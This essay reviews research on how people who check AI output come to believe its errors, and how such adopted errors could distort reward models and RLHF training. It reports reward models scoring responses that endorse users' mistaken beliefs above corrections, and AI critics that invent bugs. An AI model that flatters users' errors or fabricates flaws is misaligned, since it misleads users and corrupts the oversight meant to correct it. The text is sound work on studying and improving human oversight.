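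Participants also chose whether to watch the video, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with, or may have watched because an answer looked odd. Comparing the whole groups avoids this problem because Møller and colleagues assigned the assistants at random. With the longer videos, the published figures imply that people with the misleading assistant got a little under 45% of their answers right overall, compared with more than 70% for people who had only the videos. Access to the videos didn't prevent this large loss of accuracy because most people didn't watch them.

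Some people became suspicious when the assistant was misleading. With short videos, people checked 7.9% of answers against the video after consulting the assistant when it was accurate, and 15.7% when it was misleading. With long videos, the share rose from 9.9% to 13.8%. But people's confidence in their answers hardly changed, averaging about 4.5 out of 5 in all conditions, even among people who were mostly wrong. A supervisor who relied on reviewers to flag answers they were unsure about would have missed most of these errors.

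Møller and colleagues stress that the assistant had been right in the two previous rounds, so their result concerns people who had learned from experience to trust it. Many evaluators are in the same position because the models they check are usually right. The participants adopted the error more fully than an evaluator who ticks a box, since they wrote the false answer down as their own. But they did so within minutes, with the assistant still available, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have said the next day.

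### After the AI has gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after it stops advising them. Participants played medical staff diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. They had to call a sample positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. (For half of them, the rule was reversed.) A supposed AI labelled each picture. Its labels were right except on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which it always called positive.

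People could see the cells for themselves, and those who worked without the AI rarely got the samples that it mislabelled wrong. The table shows error rates on these samples in the two experiments that had a second phase.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2: AI first, then no help | 35% | 18% |
| 2: no help in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 3: AI first, then no help | 37% | 33% |
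| 3: no help first, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, the AI's labels added 29 percentage points to the error rate, and 13 of those points remained after the labels were removed. In the third, nearly all of the effect remained. Practicing without the AI first didn't protect people from its mistakes, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. People who had just done the task almost perfectly on their own made as many errors with the AI as people who had used it from the start.

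People also carried the AI's error over to samples it had never labelled. In the second phase, participants saw five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where neither answer was right. People who had worked with the AI chose the answer that matched its error on an average of 2.91 of the five, compared with 2.15 for people who had worked without it. In the third experiment, the figures were 3.72 and 2.65. People had therefore done more than memorise particular labels, and may have learned a slightly different rule from the one in their instructions.

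Vicente and Matute also suggest that people who had relied on the labels were slow to start looking properly again. This fits the second experiment, where errors fell once the AI had gone. It fits the third less well, because errors stayed high through ten more of the problem samples. Either explanation would mean trouble for someone who has to take over from a faulty system, but only the first explanation involves a false belief.

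When asked afterwards, 58% of those who had worked with the AI in the second experiment said they had noticed errors, as did 80.7% of participants in the third. Vicente and Matute don't say how early people noticed or how many errors they spotted. Still, noticing that a system makes mistakes doesn't stop people from copying them. After their experiment with product reviews, Wang and colleagues suggest that making people more sceptical may achieve little when they are already sceptical but don't realise how much the AI has affected them.

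A specific warning might still help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* builds on these experiments and reports that people take over less of an AI's bias when warned that it can be wrong. It also describes a case study by Kwong and co-workers in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. This is some evidence that the effect also occurs outside experiments with volunteers and invented diseases. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves in several kinds of task.

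These experiments come closer than Wen's to showing adoption, because the researchers tested people after the AI's help had ended. But people adopted a way of classifying pictures from an AI that made the same mistake every time. Vicente and Matute also tested people immediately after the help ended. A chatbot that gets a date wrong in one answer gives its reader no pattern to learn, so the risk there may be smaller. Evaluators come closest to the experimental situation when a model repeats one mistake across hundreds of outputs.

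### When the text changes the memory that checks it

According to TecnoAndroid, Mattea Sim and her colleagues believe their road-sign experiment undermines the idea that human oversight is enough to neutralise an AI's errors. Centrum.cz explains that organisations often rely on a person to catch mistakes in AI summaries. If that person saw the event and reads the summary before going back to the recording, the summary may change what she remembers. She may then check it against her altered memory, find that the two agree, and approve the error in good faith.

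This problem is hard to avoid because reviewers have to read a text to check it. It also affects the people who would otherwise make the best reviewers. An officer who was at the scene should be better able than anyone to correct a draft report, but only as long as the draft hasn't influenced her memory.

The EU's AI Act may not solve this problem. As Clubic explains, Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output. But an overseer who remembers the error as true has no reason to do so.

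The road-sign experiment doesn't show how much the AI text contributed to people's errors, because some participants may never have noticed the sign. Anyone who missed it couldn't have caught the error in the text, and the problem in that case is relying on memory. The participants also weren't reviewing the text, since the researchers asked them to recall the video, not to find mistakes. Looking for errors did help readers of the AI-generated police report.

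#### What if the reviewer has the recording?

The argument applies to checks made from memory. A reviewer who replays the video will see a yield sign, whatever she remembers. The people in Møller's experiment who watched the relevant segment mostly answered correctly, and body-camera footage reduced the effect of the errors in the police report. Centrum.cz therefore advises readers to compare a summary with the original recording or document rather than another summary.

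People who have the source don't always use it to catch errors. Wen's evaluators had the text and still approved up to 70% of the wrong answers they judged. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people with Wikipedia passages did worse if they also saw a wrong explanation from ChatGPT. People who see the explanation first may read the source to confirm it.

Memory also affects which parts of the source a reviewer consults. If she doesn't have time to compare a whole hour-long recording with its summary, she'll probably look up only what seems doubtful, and a false detail won't seem doubtful if it fits what she now remembers. To catch it, she would need to check details whether or not they seem doubtful, for instance every name, number and direction of travel, or a random sample of sentences.

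Some texts have no source that a reviewer can check. Centrum.cz mentions meeting notes and medical records as areas of concern, and many meetings and consultations aren't recorded. The argument applies in full to those cases. As a precaution, participants could write down the main points before they see the AI's version. Their notes might still be wrong, but the AI's text couldn't have influenced them.

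### What do evaluators believe afterwards?

Wen and colleagues recorded their evaluators' verdicts, and Hosking and colleagues recorded the ratings their evaluators gave and the errors they marked. Their results show that evaluators miss errors, especially when an answer is coherent or confident. Neither study measured what evaluators believed about the disputed facts a day later, so the results don't show whether evaluators came to believe the errors they missed.

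Researchers could test this by planting errors in some of the outputs in an ordinary rating session, then comparing the raters' general knowledge a few days later with that of a group that rated versions without the errors. Two papers already propose ways to study what people retain from checking AI output. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) offers a model of checking and retention, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) offers a protocol for evaluating transfer.

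To separate adoption from approval, researchers would need to know what evaluators did with each error, not only whether they approved the whole output. The errors they caught would be the most informative. An evaluator who marks a date as wrong has read it carefully and thought about it, which may help her remember the correction. Or she may remember the wrong date and forget that she marked it as a mistake, much as people in the pub-quiz experiment remembered statements but not their sources.

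## What does an adopted error do to the training of a model?

An evaluator who has come to believe that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1942 may mark down the next answer that gives the correct year, 1932. One such judgement hardly matters in a data set of more than 100,000. But a reward model learns which answers are correct only from its evaluators' judgements. If many evaluators have picked up the same wrong date, the model will learn to score that date higher, and the developer will then train the chatbot to give it.

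### From preferences to scores

Evaluators commonly see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores sets the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers one to the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

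Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match how often people chose each answer. If people chose answer A with frequency p, the fitted gap, A's score minus the other answer's, is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p).

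In a hypothetical comparison between a true answer and a false one, evaluators who reject the false claim prefer the true answer 80% of the time. Those who have adopted the claim still prefer the true answer 40% of the time, perhaps because it is better written. If half of the evaluators have adopted the claim, the group as a whole prefers the true answer 60% of the time.

The last column of the table shows what the chatbot then learns under an idealised model of training, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). In that model, training multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving the true answer by e^(β × gap), where β is how strongly the developer optimises for the score. The column assumes that β is 5 and that the chatbot gives each answer half the time before training.

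| Evaluators who adopted the claim | Preference for the true answer | Score gap | True answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 99.9% |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 | 99% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| 75% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 100% | 40% | −0.41 | 12% |

Beyond 75% adoption, the false answer scores higher, and optimising harder makes the chatbot worse. At 50%, the true answer still scores 0.41 higher, but other qualities could easily reverse that gap. If evaluators add half a point for a confident tone, a confident false answer scores higher than a cautious true one.

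The example assumes that many people compare the same two answers. In practice, developers often collect only one judgement per pair, and the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs. A wrong date for one bridge would therefore probably have no noticeable effect, but a popular misconception, or a mistake that the model makes in hundreds of outputs, could have one. The effect also depends on how often the chatbot gave the false answer before training. If it did so 1% of the time, even the shift in the bottom row of the table would raise that to only 7%.

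### Do real reward models favour false answers?

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief about the answer, or had the user challenge the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that endorsed the error scored higher on average. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of several chatbot responses, agreement with the user's error rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

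It's unclear from these scores why the reward models favoured the errors. Evaluators may have liked answers that were kind to the user, or the reward models may have lacked the facts. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that some evaluators share the user's misconception, which is the relevant case here. They conjecture that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they didn't test this.

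Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of wrong labels by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in part of a data set from the AI company Anthropic. For a small reward model, the average score gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger one, it halved at 33%. In the hypothetical example, swapping 22% of the labels at random would halve the gap. Yet the usual quality check, how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, fell by less than one percentage point with 10% of the labels swapped.

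The check counts only which answer scores higher, not by how much, so it would give the same result for a gap of 0.41 as for one of 1.39. Wu also ran the check on labels that nobody had swapped. If a developer's test labels came from the same misled evaluators as the training labels, a reward model that had learned their error would look accurate.

Random swaps imitate adopted errors poorly. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, random swaps shrink the gap between two answers without reversing it, whereas evaluators who share a false belief mislabel the same pairs in the same direction. Wu came closest to imitating this by swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs whose answers the reward model scored most similarly. The smaller model's choices then differed from those of its cleanly trained counterpart on 40% of test pairs, about twice as many as after swapping 30% at random. Evaluators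 probably also have the least knowledge to counter a false claim when the two answers are close.

### Would more evaluators help?

A developer can have several people judge each output and use the majority's answer. This works well when people make different mistakes. In the road-sign experiment, 16.4% of people were wrong after an accurate summary. If five people with that error rate judge independently, their majority is wrong only about 3% of the time. After the misleading summary, 55.2% were wrong. At that rate, the majority would be wrong about 60% of the time on a panel of five and about 85% of the time on a panel of 101, because a larger panel is more likely to choose the answer most people believe.

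These imaginary evaluators judge from memory, with no recording to check, so the 60% illustrates the high end and is not an estimate for real rating work. It is also sensitive to the exact error rate. The experiment can't rule out a true rate slightly below 50% after a misleading summary, and a large enough panel would then get the sign right.

The evaluators in this example make the same mistakes because they have all read the same text, not because they copy one another. Their errors are therefore correlated across many outputs, some misleading and some not, which limits how much a panel can improve on a single evaluator. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that N evaluators whose correctness has an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, five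 evaluators are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and no number of them is equivalent to more than five.

The clearest measurements come from panels of AI models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, and their majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors explain only part of this gap, because a majority vote also gives weak models the same weight as strong ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), treating AI judges' votes as independent made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that allowed for correlated votes found no significant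 difference.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) found that removing highly inconsistent human annotators from RLHF data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency had been random noise, it should mostly have cancelled out. But harm is partly a matter of opinion, so this is weak evidence of how often majorities get facts wrong.

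Developers also use agreement between evaluators as evidence of quality. After the misleading summary, two people would agree on the sign only about half the time, which would at least alert the developer to a problem. Agreement becomes misleading when more people adopt the error. If 90% of people gave the false answer, two of them would agree 82% of the time, compared with 73% after the accurate summary. For mixed panels of people and AI, *JABER* (2026) proposes a statistical model that jointly estimates whether the current label is correct and whether the judges share a bias, so it doesn't have to treat agreement as proof.

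### From one output to the next

An adopted error can do more damage than a missed one because the evaluator uses it to judge later answers. If she approves an answer that wrongly gives the year as 1942, and believes it, she may reject the next answer for correctly saying 1932. The reward model then gets two wrong labels from one error.

Repetition could make this worse if a model gives the same false date in many samples. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) summarises research in which statements seemed truer the more often people had met them, though less so after a longer delay. The effect does not appear when people rate a statement's truth the first time they see it. So repetition may have little effect on evaluators who have to decide whether each claim is accurate, but it may still mislead those who only choose the more helpful answer.

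No known experiment has tested this in rating work by planting a false claim in one output and recording how evaluators judge a later output that contradicts it. There is evidence that earlier items affect later ratings in other ways. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after several very subjective texts in a row. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) cites a 2016 study by Newell and Ruths in which people's image labels depended on their previous tasks. The Estonian annotators each saw the texts in a different random order, which spreads such effects across different texts. Random order would help less against a false date that appears in hundreds of outputs, because every annotator would eventually see it.

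An evaluator's general trust in the AI may carry over less than a specific false claim does. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports. Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong had no effect on how people corrected the later ones. The experiment tested the effect of the AI's reliability, and each suggestion was about a different figure, so people had no false claim to carry forward.

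Evaluators can also defend an answer they never chose. Wu had 50 people pick the better of two AI answers, 20 times each. In four of the 20 rounds, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant rejected an answer that claimed Lucifer is a planet, then praised it for its "specific and accurate information". In older experiments that Wu cites, such swaps changed which faces people later preferred and how they intended to vote. If the same happens with text, justifying a false answer could make an evaluator more likely to favour it next time, but Wu didn't test later choices.

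### Answering before reading

One remedy is to have evaluators record their own answer before they see the model's. The developer then has at least one judgement that the output can't have influenced.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both independently and with advice from an AI. On average, their final estimates moved about halfway from their own figure to the AI's, and the AI appeared to influence them more under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as good as the expert, so the result isn't evidence of poor judgement. But an expert who says 40% and sees an AI say 60% will typically settle near 50%, whichever of them was right.

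Experts held on to their own ratings more firmly in *EduPanel* (2026), where they checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts flagged only 44% of the assessments with planted errors, and they also flagged 10% of the correct ones. They revised their own rating in 21% of the cases with a planted error, but only 17% of those revisions, or about 11 out of 312 ratings, counted as misdirection. The experts' own ratings would therefore have been much better training data than their approval of the AI's assessments. These figures don't show that rating the videos first protected the experts, since they include no comparison with experts who saw the AI's assessment first.

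Extra steps also take effort, which evaluators may avoid. When Beck and colleagues required people to supply the correct figure for every error they flagged, people accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, whereas in the robbery and road-sign experiments, trust in AI made no detectable difference to memory. Perhaps scepticism helps people more when they are looking for mistakes than when they are trying to remember something.

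#### When to look at the source

It is less clear whether evaluators should see the source before the output, because two lines of research support different answers. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 289 people estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi. A suggested number influenced their estimates more when they saw it before the background information than after. This supports showing evaluators the source first, so that they don't read it with the model's answer in mind.

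But participants in the road-sign experiment saw the source first and still adopted the error, so reading the source first is not enough if the evaluator relies on her memory of it. To account for both findings, she could read the source, write down her answer, read the output, and return to the source wherever her answer and the output differ. No known experiment has compared these reading orders for people reviewing AI text. Few developers would want to pay for two readings of long documents.

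### One claim at a time

Developers could also split an output into separate claims and give them to different evaluators. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) provides a reason to try this. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence, so one false sentence should make the whole summary unfaithful. The study used five language models to check individual sentences in four collections of summaries, and compared the results with the single label that people had given each summary. In two collections, the human labels matched the average of the sentence scores better than they matched the strict rule for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

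Human evaluators seem to have labelled summaries faithful when they were mostly right. In the four collections, 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator reread 78 of these sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people catch more errors when they judge claims separately, but it seems likely, since readers of error-filled stories did better when they had to check each sentence. Splitting the claims among evaluators also means that one who adopts a false date can't use it against the other claims in that output. But five people who judge the same false claim can still all believe it. A chatbot can also mislead by selecting true facts, as in the conspiracy experiments, and nobody would notice this by checking one claim at a time.

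### Critiques written by an AI

Developers can also give evaluators an AI critique, in which a second model points out flaws in the output. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes critics trained for this at OpenAI. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones 63% of the time, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that evaluators had rated "flawless". So errors that evaluators approve do end up in training data, although nobody knows how many of those evaluators believed them.

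The critic models also invented bugs, and McAleese and colleagues warn that these could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, but they still reported some.

Newer models still make things up in critiques. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) had AI systems review scientific papers from the text alone. Gemini 3 Pro, which had not seen the plots in one paper, claimed they were two-dimensional and objected that a caption mentioned a "z-axis". Such comments were rare, but an author or evaluator who trusted one could come to believe that a correct paper contained an error.

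A critic can also do harm by missing an error. If it learned from much the same data as the model it checks, it may share the model's misconceptions, and its approval then gives the evaluator another reason to believe the error. In *EduPanel*, experts checking an AI's judgements let more than half of the planted errors through. Making the critic quote the line of code or source passage behind each objection might help by giving the evaluator something to check besides another fluent text, but it wouldn't reveal the errors the critic missed.
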